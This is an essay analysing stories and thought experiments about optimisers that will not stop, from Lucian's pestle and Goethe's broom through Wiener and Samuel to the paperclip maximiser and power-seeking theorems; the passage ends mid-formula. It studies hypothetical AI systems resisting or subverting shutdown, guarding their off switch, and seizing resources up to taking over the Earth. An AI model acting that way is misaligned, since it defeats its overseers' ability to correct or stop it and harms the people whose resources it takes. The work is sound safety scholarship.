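# Thought experiments about optimisers that cannot be stopped

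## The pattern the stories share, and the terms needed to discuss it

An optimiser is anything that chooses its actions by how well they bring about some result. Storytellers have long imagined optimisers that carry on after their owners want them to stop, and in recent decades researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have turned such stories into arguments. The best-known old story is Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling*, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". While his master is out, an apprentice casts a spell that makes a broom carry water. The broom fills the bath, as he wanted, but then keeps fetching water because he has forgotten the word that would stop it. Newer examples include the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips out of everything it can reach, and a robot that guards its own off switch.

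In each story, somebody sets a device to work on a goal, the device does well, and it carries on after its owner wants it to stop. Carrying on is a problem only when it conflicts with the owner's wishes, since some devices, such as clocks, are meant to keep running. The stories give quite different causes for this conflict, and people who argue about them often have different causes in mind without noticing. It helps to separate five causes, because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

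### Five reasons why a device does not stop

The simplest reason a device cannot be stopped is that it has no *stop command*, meaning an instruction that ends the device's activity when its owner gives it. A firework has none, so once lit it burns until the powder runs out. A burglar alarm has one, but nobody can use it while the only person who knows the code is on holiday. Goethe's broom also has one, but the apprentice does not know it, and the poem ends when the old sorcerer returns and speaks it. The apprentice calls the broom spiteful and complains that it will not listen, but nothing in the poem suggests that it would disobey the proper command.

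A device can also lack a *completion test*, a condition inside it by which it detects that it has finished. A bath tap has a stop command, its handle, but if left running it fills an empty bath and an overflowing one at the same rate, because nothing in the tap responds to the water level. A thermostat, by contrast, compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and cuts the heating when the two match. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) emphasises this difference. It describes purposeful behaviour as aimed at a final condition; a target-seeking torpedo has one, but a clock does not. Reaching that condition requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot. The paper also notes that feedback can go wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light and corrects itself too strongly swings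 past the light, then swings back further, missing by more each time.

A device that has a test and passes it may still carry on if it can raise the chance or the amount of success a little further. This is *endless improvement*. For example, someone locks the front door, tries the handle, gets as far as the garden gate, and walks back to try the handle again. They know the goal and believe the door is probably locked, but a small doubt remains, and one more check would shrink it. They stop only when they have to catch the bus, because a locked door is not enough to end the checking.

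*Resistance to stopping* means acting to prevent, delay or ignore one's own shutdown. Researchers who test for it call it "shutdown resistance". For example, a child reading past bedtime might hear a parent on the stairs, switch off the lamp, and wait to go on reading. A working stop command is not enough to stop a system that resists, because the system's own actions affect whether the command is given and whether it has any effect. An observer can easily confuse resistance with the lack of a stop command, since the apprentice would see the broom keep fetching water in either case. Telling the two apart requires giving the device a command it can receive and carry out, and watching what happens.

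Lastly, the device may have everything needed to stop it, but people cannot act in time or do not act. This is *late intervention*. Milk boils over while the cook answers the door, even though the stove's knob works. Speed can have the same result. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake striking at a frog so fast that a signal from its eye would probably not reach its muscles in time to change the strike. The owner of a very fast machine has much the same problem. Late intervention can also happen without surprise, as when a householder watches a damp patch spread across the ceiling for a year without acting.

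One story may combine several of these reasons. A tap floods a bathroom because it has no completion test and because its owner is on the telephone. The reasons can also differ between versions of the same story. Goethe's broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops it. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, retold the version from Disney's film *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His broom runs a program that scores outcomes. It keeps pouring to become still surer that the cauldron is full, and if it is clever enough, it has an incentive to subvert attempts to shut it down. The objection that any sensible engineer would write down the password therefore answers Goethe's version but not Soares's, which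 involves endless improvement and resistance to shutdown.

### Agents, goals and utilities

Endless improvement and resistance are claims about how a device chooses, and the arguments for them take their terms from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses *agent* to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goal. The number need not measure pleasure or money. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a record of what the agent prefers, so they can write down a utility function for someone who has never heard of one.

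Agents rarely know exactly what their actions will lead to. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walk with a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, which gives an expected utility of 4.

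- Take it: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

An *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, takes the umbrella. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk without it. The outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the maximiser leaves it. Its choice therefore depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

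The same kind of calculation applies to the worrier at the gate. Let a locked door be worth 10 and an unlocked one 0, and suppose that each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. At 99 per cent confidence the expected utility is 9.9, and one more check raises it to 9.99. If checking doesn't itself lower utility, a maximiser walks back for that 0.09, and then again for the next 0.009. If each trip lowers utility by 0.1, the loss exceeds the gain and the maximiser catches the bus. Whether it stops therefore depends on whether its utility function contains anything besides the lock. Researchers who want a device to stop sooner use the term *mild optimisation* for pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme.

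A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the example of filling in a tax return. Nobody feels a drive to do it, but it averts trouble that would interfere with almost anything else a person might want. The paper defends two theses that recur throughout the debate. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. The sand-counter, for example, has a reason to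 stay on even if it does not fear death, because it cannot count once it is switched off.

This explains resistance to shutdown without assuming malice or a will to live. It also raises what researchers call the *shutdown problem*, which is how to design an agent that does useful work, stops when its owner tells it to, and does not try to influence whether the owner gives that instruction.

The AI systems that people now compare with the broom are mostly built on *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it first to continue text, then to follow instructions and do tasks. It becomes an *AI agent* when people give it tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, and leave it to take many steps towards a task. The word "agent" can mislead, because it describes how people set up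 and use the system and leaves open whether the system has a final goal or maximises a utility function.

### What a thought experiment can do

The Roman poet Lucretius asked what would happen if someone threw a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) takes this as a model of the method, which is to imagine a situation, let it run, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. The example also shows how the method fails, because Lucretius had not considered that space might be finite and still have no edge, like a circle.

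One use of a thought experiment is to show that something is possible. A single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute a general claim such as "a device that does exactly what its owner asked cannot harm him". Philosophers gave up defining knowledge as justified true belief largely because Edmund Gettier described imaginary people who had a justified true belief but, intuitively, not knowledge. But Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and does not imply that anyone would find it easy to build a superintelligent agent with a goal of their choosing. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes insisted that a legitimate thought experiment must not break the known laws of nature. By her standard, the story of the enchanted broom proves nothing until someone replaces the magic with a mechanism that obeys those laws, as Soares tried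 to do.

A thought experiment can also expose a hidden premise. Judith Thomson asked her readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. The violinist has a right to life, yet it seems that they may unhook themselves. An argument that they must stay connected because of that right assumes, without saying so, that a right to life includes a right to whatever sustains it. "If it misbehaves, we will switch it off" also has a hidden premise, which the story of the robot that guards its off switch exposes. It assumes that the device will not interfere with the switch. That may well be true of a particular machine, in which case the reassurance stands, but someone has to check whether it is true.

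A vivid story can also make an outcome *seem likely*, but this is by far its weakest use. A story can provide a counterexample or expose a premise even if its events would never happen. But an outcome's probability depends on all the ways things could go, and a story describes only one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the people most alarmed about AI, describes the problem in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on Read the Sequences. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from statements that an author invented and selected to make good fiction. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. To show what honest fiction would look like, Yudkowsky sends a hero into an alien spaceship armed with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability),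 a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent). Nobody would read such a story, so a storyteller has to pick one weapon, and each choice like this makes the tale more vivid and less probable. Ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely have only about an 11 per cent chance of all being true.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that the question "will it be like *The Matrix*?" comes from fiction rather than evidence. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Singling out a scenario as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, and about 98 of those are needed just to make it worth considering. Someone who starts with that question has therefore skipped nearly all the work. Storytellers also select for drama. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films do not show humankind suddenly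 going extinct without warning, however probable that may be, because it would be no fun to watch. People also remember fiction as if it were precedent. Yudkowsky once caught himself explaining that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel seemed weak only because he had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

The warning applies to all sides. Sceptics who dismiss a danger because it sounds like *The Terminator* are also letting a film shape their view. The paperclip maximiser is fiction too, and retelling it adds no evidence. A useful check is to change a detail of a story and see whether the ending still follows. If each bucket carried a small penalty, like the worrier's walk back from the gate, the broom might never cause a flood.

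Intuition still has some value. The physicist Ernst Mach held that thought experiments draw on "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. For example, people who picture a loop of chain hanging over a frictionless double slope know that it will not start circling by itself, because they know that perpetual motion does not happen. *Thought experiments* (Gooding, 1998) reports that empiricists think all such reasoning relies on hidden empirical information. If so, a story is a fair guide to what is likely when its readers have plenty of relevant experience. Readers have plenty with overflowing baths and stubborn children, but very little with machines more capable than themselves. The only way to learn how often a stop command fails on such machines is to give it to real ones and count the failures.

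## Brooms, mills and golems, and what Norbert Wiener took from them

The oldest known version of the apprentice's story appears in a satire on gullible philosophers, *Philopseudes sive incredulus* ("The Lover of Lies, or the Doubter"), by the Greek writer Lucian. In it, a rich old man, Eucrates, entertains learned guests with tales of the supernatural while a sceptic, Tychiades, listens in disgust. Harland (2022), in *Egyptian wisdom*, dates Lucian's satires to about the 160s CE, and the classicist Daniel Ogden, in *The Love of Wisdom and the Love of Lies*, calls the dialogue the tale's "original home".

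Eucrates says that as a young man he travelled through Egypt with a magician called Pancrates. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates dressed a broom or a pestle in clothes and said a spell over it, and it fetched water, bought provisions and cooked. When he had no more use for it, he turned it back with another spell. Pancrates would not share the secret, so Eucrates hid in the dark and overheard the three-syllable spell that started it. The next day he tried the spell on the pestle and told it to carry water. When it had filled the jar, Eucrates told it to stop and become a pestle again, but it went on pouring until the house flooded. He cut it in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar. Then Pancrates came back, turned both halves back into wood, and left his pupil for good.

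In this story, Pancrates regularly uses a stop command that Eucrates has never heard. When a guest asks Eucrates whether he can still bring a pestle to life, he answers "only half way". The pestle also has no test for completion, so it keeps carrying water after the jar is full. (Lucian does not explain how the same sort of servant knew when to stop buying provisions.) The pestle looks wilful because it obeys "carry water" in plain speech but ignores "stop". But Pancrates has no trouble with it, which suggests that the problem is Eucrates' ignorance of the command.

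Goethe's ballad of 1797 keeps the flood and the axe, but its apprentice has forgotten the word that ends the spell, whereas Eucrates never learned it. Goethe's apprentice could therefore have saved himself by writing the word down. In *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, an essay that casts AI companies as the apprentice, De Backer (2026) quotes the lines in which the boy begs the broom to stop and realises that he has forgotten the word. In both versions the axe makes things worse because it breaks the wood but leaves the spell intact. Goethe's master then sends the broom back to its corner and says that only the old master should call up such spirits, and for his own purposes.

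Modern summaries often omit that the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the broom. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), for example, his panicked commands to stop simply "go unheeded". This is accurate, but a reader who knows only the summary will think the broom received a valid order and refused it.

Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) removes the words altogether. Mickey Mouse borrows the sorcerer's hat and brings the broom to life with gestures. When he chops it up, every splinter grows into a new broom with its own buckets. He is still searching a huge book of spells, afloat on the flood, when the sorcerer returns and parts the water with a wave of his hands. De Backer complains that the film made the disaster reversible, since the water vanishes and nobody gets hurt. The film also makes the cause harder to identify, because viewers can't tell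 whether Mickey has forgotten the stop command, never learned it, or lacks the power to give it. This vagueness may have made it easier for Soares to invent a program for the broom.

In the Grimms' "Sweet Porridge", a hungry girl receives a pot that cooks porridge when she says "Cook, little pot" and stops when she says "Stop, little pot". One day, while the girl is out, her mother starts the pot and eats her fill, but does not know the words to stop it. Porridge fills the kitchen, the house and the street. Only one house is still clear when the girl comes home and stops the pot, and anyone who wants to get back into town has to eat their way there.

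In the Norwegian tale "Why the Sea Is Salt", collected by Asbjørnsen and Moe, a poor man owns a hand mill that grinds out whatever he asks for, and he has learned how to stop it. His rich brother buys it without learning this, orders herring and broth, and nearly drowns in the broth. He runs next door to the poor man for help and has to pay him to take the mill back. Later a skipper acquires the mill, hurries off to sea before anyone can teach him to stop it, and tells it to grind salt. The salt sinks the ship, and the mill is still grinding on the sea bed. This is the only one of these stories in which nobody who can stop the magic arrives in time, because the skipper has left everyone who knows the command on shore.

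A golem, in Jewish legend, is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with holy words. In a Prague story that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, Rabbi Loew's wife sets the golem to fill the water barrels before Passover. It keeps carrying water after they are full and floods the house, until the rabbi stops it by telling it in ordinary speech that it has done enough. The flood could have been prevented if the golem had been able to tell when the barrels were full, or if someone had been there to stop it.

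### Whether any of these devices resists

None of these devices has a working test for when its task is complete, and all except the golem are used by someone who does not know the stop command. In most of the stories the damage grows because help comes late, as the person who could stop the device is at the market, out of the house or on land. None of the stories involves endless improvement. The broom, for example, carries its hundredth bucket for the same reason as its first.

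The water-carriers, the pot and the mill also don't resist being stopped. Each stops at once when somebody gives the right command, and none of them hides or guards that command. The brooms in *Fantasia* come closest to resisting, since they push past Mickey when he tries to shut them out, but he is only blocking their route to the water.

Some golem legends come closer. Jacob Grimm published one in 1808 about a golem that grows every day and has the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Rubbing out the first letter leaves the word for "dead", and the golem collapses into clay. One careless owner lets his golem grow until he can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he wipes away the letter, but the clay falls and crushes him. The golem obeys throughout. The danger comes from its size, which puts the letter out of its owner's reach and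 makes erasing it deadly. In another version, which the rabbi Jacob Emden recorded in the eighteenth century, the golem injures its maker's face while he is removing the holy name. The story is too short to establish whether the golem was resisting or the injury was an accident.

In Soares's version, the broom resists being stopped because its task gives it a reason to. Nothing in these older stories resists for that reason, so they illustrate badly designed controls well but are poor examples of a device that defends itself.

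### Wiener's argument from speed and literal wishes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had co-written the 1943 paper on purposeful machines, turned the tales into an argument about real technology. He presented it in a lecture in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May. Wiener (1960) begins *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting entirely the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener thought that machines could surprise their makers, and that the makers could be too slow to interfere.

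His evidence that machines can surprise their programmers was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose one move captures a piece but loses two units of mobility, while another captures nothing but gains two units. If a piece has weight 3 and a unit of mobility has weight 1, the capture scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the other move scores 2, so the machine doesn't capture. A learning machine also reviews its past games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. If it raises the weight of a piece to 6, the capture scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the machine now chooses it, although no programmer has changed the weights. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of practice the checkers machines could clearly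 beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they escape "completely effective control".

Surprise alone would not matter much if people could work out what the machine was doing and step in. Wiener grants that in principle people may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. His worry is about "later". A driver who sees the wall and brakes has understood the situation perfectly well, and may still hit the wall. Put as an inequality, his point is that stopping a machine helps only if

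time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

A good off switch only helps an operator act faster, which Wiener argues is not enough. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, someone with a hand on the switch of a very fast machine may not know until too late that it is time to press it.

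Here Wiener brings in the sorcerer's apprentice, but he shifts the emphasis from not knowing the right charm to the time it takes to find it. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. The factory is slow compared with electronics, and the owner could have shut it down on any day in those six months, but it can still ruin him because the bottles pile up before he learns that he should.

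Wiener then describes a different fault, that the magic in many tales is literal-minded. His main example is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200. They use the second wish to ask for him back, something knocks at the door, and they use the last wish to send it away.

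The paw can stop. It delivers exactly £200, and it even grants a wish that cancels the previous one. The problem is the wish for money, which left out the condition that the son should live. An off switch would not have saved him, because he was already dead by the time his parents knew what they had asked for.

People nearly always state their purposes badly, and usually get away with it because they can see things going wrong and correct them. They can't do this with a machine that is too fast to interrupt, so Wiener writes that they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Later writers often quote this sentence as a general warning about goals, but in the article it applies only when nobody can interfere effectively once the machine has started. If people can watch a machine and halt it in time, they can recover from a badly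 worded purpose with some trouble and a second attempt.

Wiener worried most about nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to press the button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to decide how to score them. If the scoring left out something the country cares about, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. The purpose given to the machine would almost certainly be a poor copy of what the country wants, and there would be no time to correct it.

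### The handle and the failsafe

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the same stories and said more about remedies. Despite the title, he mentions the golem of Prague only in passing and leaves out the flood. He retells Goethe's poem with some sympathy for the apprentice, whose laziness reminds him of the boy who was supposed to work the valves of an early steam engine by hand. The boy tied the valve cord to a moving part instead, which led to automatic valves.

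The book explains more clearly why interruption matters. People usually reach a goal by checking their progress and turning back when it disappoints them. If engineers build all of this feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they lose those chances to turn back. Wiener says that he would hate to be aboard for the first trial of a car that steers by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He wanted machines to have a stop command and somebody in a position to use it, so he did not think that they were unstoppable by nature.

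Wiener also explains why he would not rely on a "failsafe" design, which makes a device fail harmlessly, such as a pump that empties itself instead of bursting. He calls this legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised, because such dangers "do not bear a label on their face".

Wiener also describes what he calls the gadget worshipper, who admires machines partly because they take responsibility off his hands. He compares this with giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that no one has to feel certain of having killed. An operator who likes the machine because it relieves him of responsibility is unlikely to overrule it, even with plenty of time and a working way to stop it.

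For tasks that people cannot reduce to rules, Wiener suggests that human judgement should remain part of the machine's standard of success. His example is translation. Nobody can write down complete rules for a good translation, so the natural test of a machine that learns to translate is whether its readers get the same impression as readers of the original. This addresses the problem of a badly chosen goal more directly than a way to stop the machine does. However, it is practical only when a poor result does little harm, as when readers reject a bad translation. A country cannot learn to handle nuclear war by repeated trials.

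Resistance to being stopped plays almost no part in any of this. Wiener comes closest to it in the 1960 article when he makes a comparison with slavery. Masters want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but he thinks complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing his Roman owner. He also cites the *Arabian Nights* story of a jinni who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The jinni has plans of his own, and the fisherman survives only by flattering him into climbing back into his jar. But Wiener's main argument applies equally to machines with no will of their own, such as a bottle factory.

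### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that had impressed Wiener, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argues that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified. To think otherwise, he says, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

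Much of this is right. It rules out the jinni with a grudge, and it weakens the comparison with slaves, who had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them. It also shows that the checkers example was exaggerated. A programmer who loses to his own program has not lost control of it in any alarming sense, since he can switch it off mid-game. The program's originality was limited too. It could change the weights, but it chose among factors that people had given it, and Wiener noted that such machines were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy from start to finish.

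The reply to the point about unforeseen strategy, though, depends on two meanings of "put in". Everything did come from Samuel in the sense that he put in the rule for adjusting the weights, and that rule and the record of games determined what the weights became. But he did not know what they would be, just as someone who writes a program to multiply large numbers does not know the answers. Wiener's argument requires only this ignorance, because a strategy can follow entirely from the programmer's instructions and still surprise the programmer. Samuel's own program is a good example, since he could hardly have lost to it if he had foreseen all its moves. The developers of a modern language model can foresee far less, since they choose neither the weights nor the factors being weighted.

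The argument about literal wishes already assumes that machines follow instructions, so pointing out that they do doesn't answer it. The monkey's paw is frightening because it does what its owner said and nothing else. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also allow for a possibility missing from the old tales. If a machine can derive further aims from the one its programmer gave it, those aims could include keeping itself running, without the machine needing a will of its own.

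The reply is weakest on speed. People take just as long to notice that something is wrong whether the intention came from the machine or from its programmer. The owner of the bottle factory chose maximum productivity himself and the factory ran as he instructed, but he still went bankrupt. A good answer to Wiener would have to show that people will generally notice and act in time, or that they can build machines that wait for them. That depends on the particular machines and the people who run them, so a general principle about where intentions come from cannot settle it.

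Samuel later offered more practical evidence. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified", while computers did a great deal of good. Two decades without a disaster are evidence against anyone who expected trouble as soon as machines began to learn. But Samuel also observes that the automatic factory had been slow to arrive, because connecting computers to the physical world was harder than people had expected, and that computers had mostly been used to store and process information. Wiener's warning was about machines that were both fast and impossible to interrupt, and few of those computers were both.

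By then the two men disagreed less than the word "refutation" suggests. Samuel thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. But he also quoted Wiener's remark from the early 1950s that the dangers of the machine are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, and called it still valid. Both expected the mistakes to be human, but Wiener doubted that people would always catch them in time.

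## Goals with no upper limit: the paperclip maximiser

Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner by making as many bottles as possible, but it could not look for more sand, take out a loan or keep the owner away from the controls. Later thought experiments are about what a machine with such a goal would do if it could also make plans.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with suggesting that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been neither proved nor disproved more than 160 years later. Minsky's scenario doesn't require the program to be hostile to people,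 only to build the computers it needs from whatever is available. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a reference entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, extends the damage to the whole solar system and says only that the idea "possibly" comes from Minsky.

Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser to philosophers in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, might have, he picked making as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers gave the machine that goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine manages production in a factory, and its final goal is to maximise the output of paperclips. Bostrom uses the scenario to illustrate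 the danger of building something so capable without knowing how to give it a safe goal, and does not predict that it will happen.

Yudkowsky had a different failure in mind when he mentioned a paperclip maximiser on a mailing list in March 2003. He has since explained that he meant tiny, worthless molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Nobody in his version asks for them. The developers try to give the machine a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one, which it can best satisfy by filling space with the shapes. Similarly, evolution gave people a liking for sweetness because sugar carries energy, and people now satisfy it with sweeteners that carry almost none.

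The two versions call for different remedies. Bostrom's factory manager, like the monkey's paw, pursues the goal somebody gave it, so a better choice of goal would have prevented the disaster. Yudkowsky's developers chose a good goal, but the machine acquired a different one, so they need a way to find out which goal it actually has. The common objection that nobody would be silly enough to ask for unlimited paperclips therefore works only against Bostrom's version.

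### The premises of the argument

Once the machine has its goal, both versions rely on the same argument. It has five premises:

1. The goal has no ceiling, so one more paperclip always makes the outcome better.
2. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function contains nothing but paperclips.
3. More resources mean more paperclips, and those resources include the ones that people need to live.
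4. Greater intelligence does not lead the agent to a better goal.
5. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from carrying out its plans.

If all five premises hold, the agent converts everything it can reach into paperclips, and the people who wanted a limited number of them die. Most critics accept that inference but dispute how likely a real machine is to satisfy all the premises at once.

Minsky's machine doesn't quite fit the premise of a goal with no upper limit, since it can settle a conjecture only once. But there is no obvious limit to the amount of computing that might help. Until the machine finds a proof, another supercomputer raises its chance of finding one, and a machine with no other goal has no reason not to mine the metal to build it.

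A small calculation shows how much an upper limit matters. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has two plans. Plan A is to run its factory quietly, which yields 1 million clips for certain. Plan B is to seize the world's steel, which has a 1 per cent chance of yielding 1 trillion clips and otherwise yields none.

- Plan A: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1 million clips
- Plan B: 0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10 billion clips

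Plan B wins by a factor of 10,000, although it fails 99 times out of 100. Now suppose that clips beyond the first million count for nothing. Success with Plan B is then worth no more than Plan A, so its expected value drops to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and Plan A wins by a factor of 100. The agent is equally clever and equally indifferent to people in both cases. (A ceiling brings problems of its own, because an agent that wants exactly a million clips may never finish making sure that it has them.)

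An agent whose score has no upper limit can also turn down the gamble. Suppose each tenfold increase in clips is worth one more point, so that 1 million clips score 6, 1 trillion score 12, and having no clips scores 0. More clips are still always better, but Plan B is now worth only 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

| How the agent values clips | Plan A | Plan B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip counts equally | 1 million | 10 billion | B |
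| Clips beyond 1 million count for nothing | 1 million | 10,000 | A |
| Each tenfold increase adds one point | 6 | 0.12 | A |

No possible prize would persuade this last agent to accept a 1 per cent chance of success, because Plan B would have to offer 10^600 clips and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But the agent is still not safe, because it switches to Plan B once the chance of success passes one half (0.5 × 12 = 6). Diminishing returns deter it from long shots but not from a theft that will probably work.

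All these calculations assume that the agent chooses by average outcome. A common argument for expecting this of advanced machines is that others could exploit an agent whose choices fit no utility function by offering it a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Training or competition would then tend to eliminate such agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that argument, though he adopts the assumption for his own proofs. If the agent doesn't choose this way, it might still make a great many paperclips, but it need not take Plan B.

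The premise about resources is easy to accept for paperclips, which are made of metal. Instrumental convergence extends it to goals in general. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources regardless of the risk to anyone else. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning things a system will tend to do unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists resources alongside survival, better technology, greater intelligence and protection of the agent's own goal. People take the paperclip story seriously because systems with completely different goals would also have a use for the Earth.

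The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine clever enough to take over the Earth could still devote itself to making paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, so a more intelligent maximiser would make more paperclips. It may understand that people think the project insane, yet have no reason to care. Some philosophers can reject this argument because they believe that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being motivated by it. But even if Bostrom is right, the thesis alone does not make a brilliant paperclip maximiser a serious danger. Tarsney points out that the case for danger also requires an argument that developers will find it hard to give machines the goals they want, or at least hard to be confident before release that they have succeeded. Tarsney thinks it unclear whether that will be true.

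Outside resistance lowers Plan B's chance of success. Because every clip counts equally, that chance has to fall below one in a million before the maximiser prefers Plan A, so guards who foil 9,999 attempts out of 10,000 would not deter it. Much weaker defences deter human thieves, because they have other things to lose and only so much use for the money. Trade would deter the maximiser more effectively than guards. If buying steel on the open market brought in 100 billion clips for certain, seizing it would need a better than 10 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. The story leaves out both guards and trade by supposing that the machine is so far ahead of everyone else that it would almost certainly win.

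### What the theorems prove about power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it mathematically, partly because some critics thought that talk of power-seeking machines simply attributed human instincts to software.

They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its actions move it between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy yields the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next step matters, while near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

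In one of their examples, an agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two linked states, only one of which lets the agent stay put. The third leads to a similar room on the right, where the agent can stay in either state. Suppose nobody knows what the agent wants, so each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The reward in shutdown averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3.

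Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent can get from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

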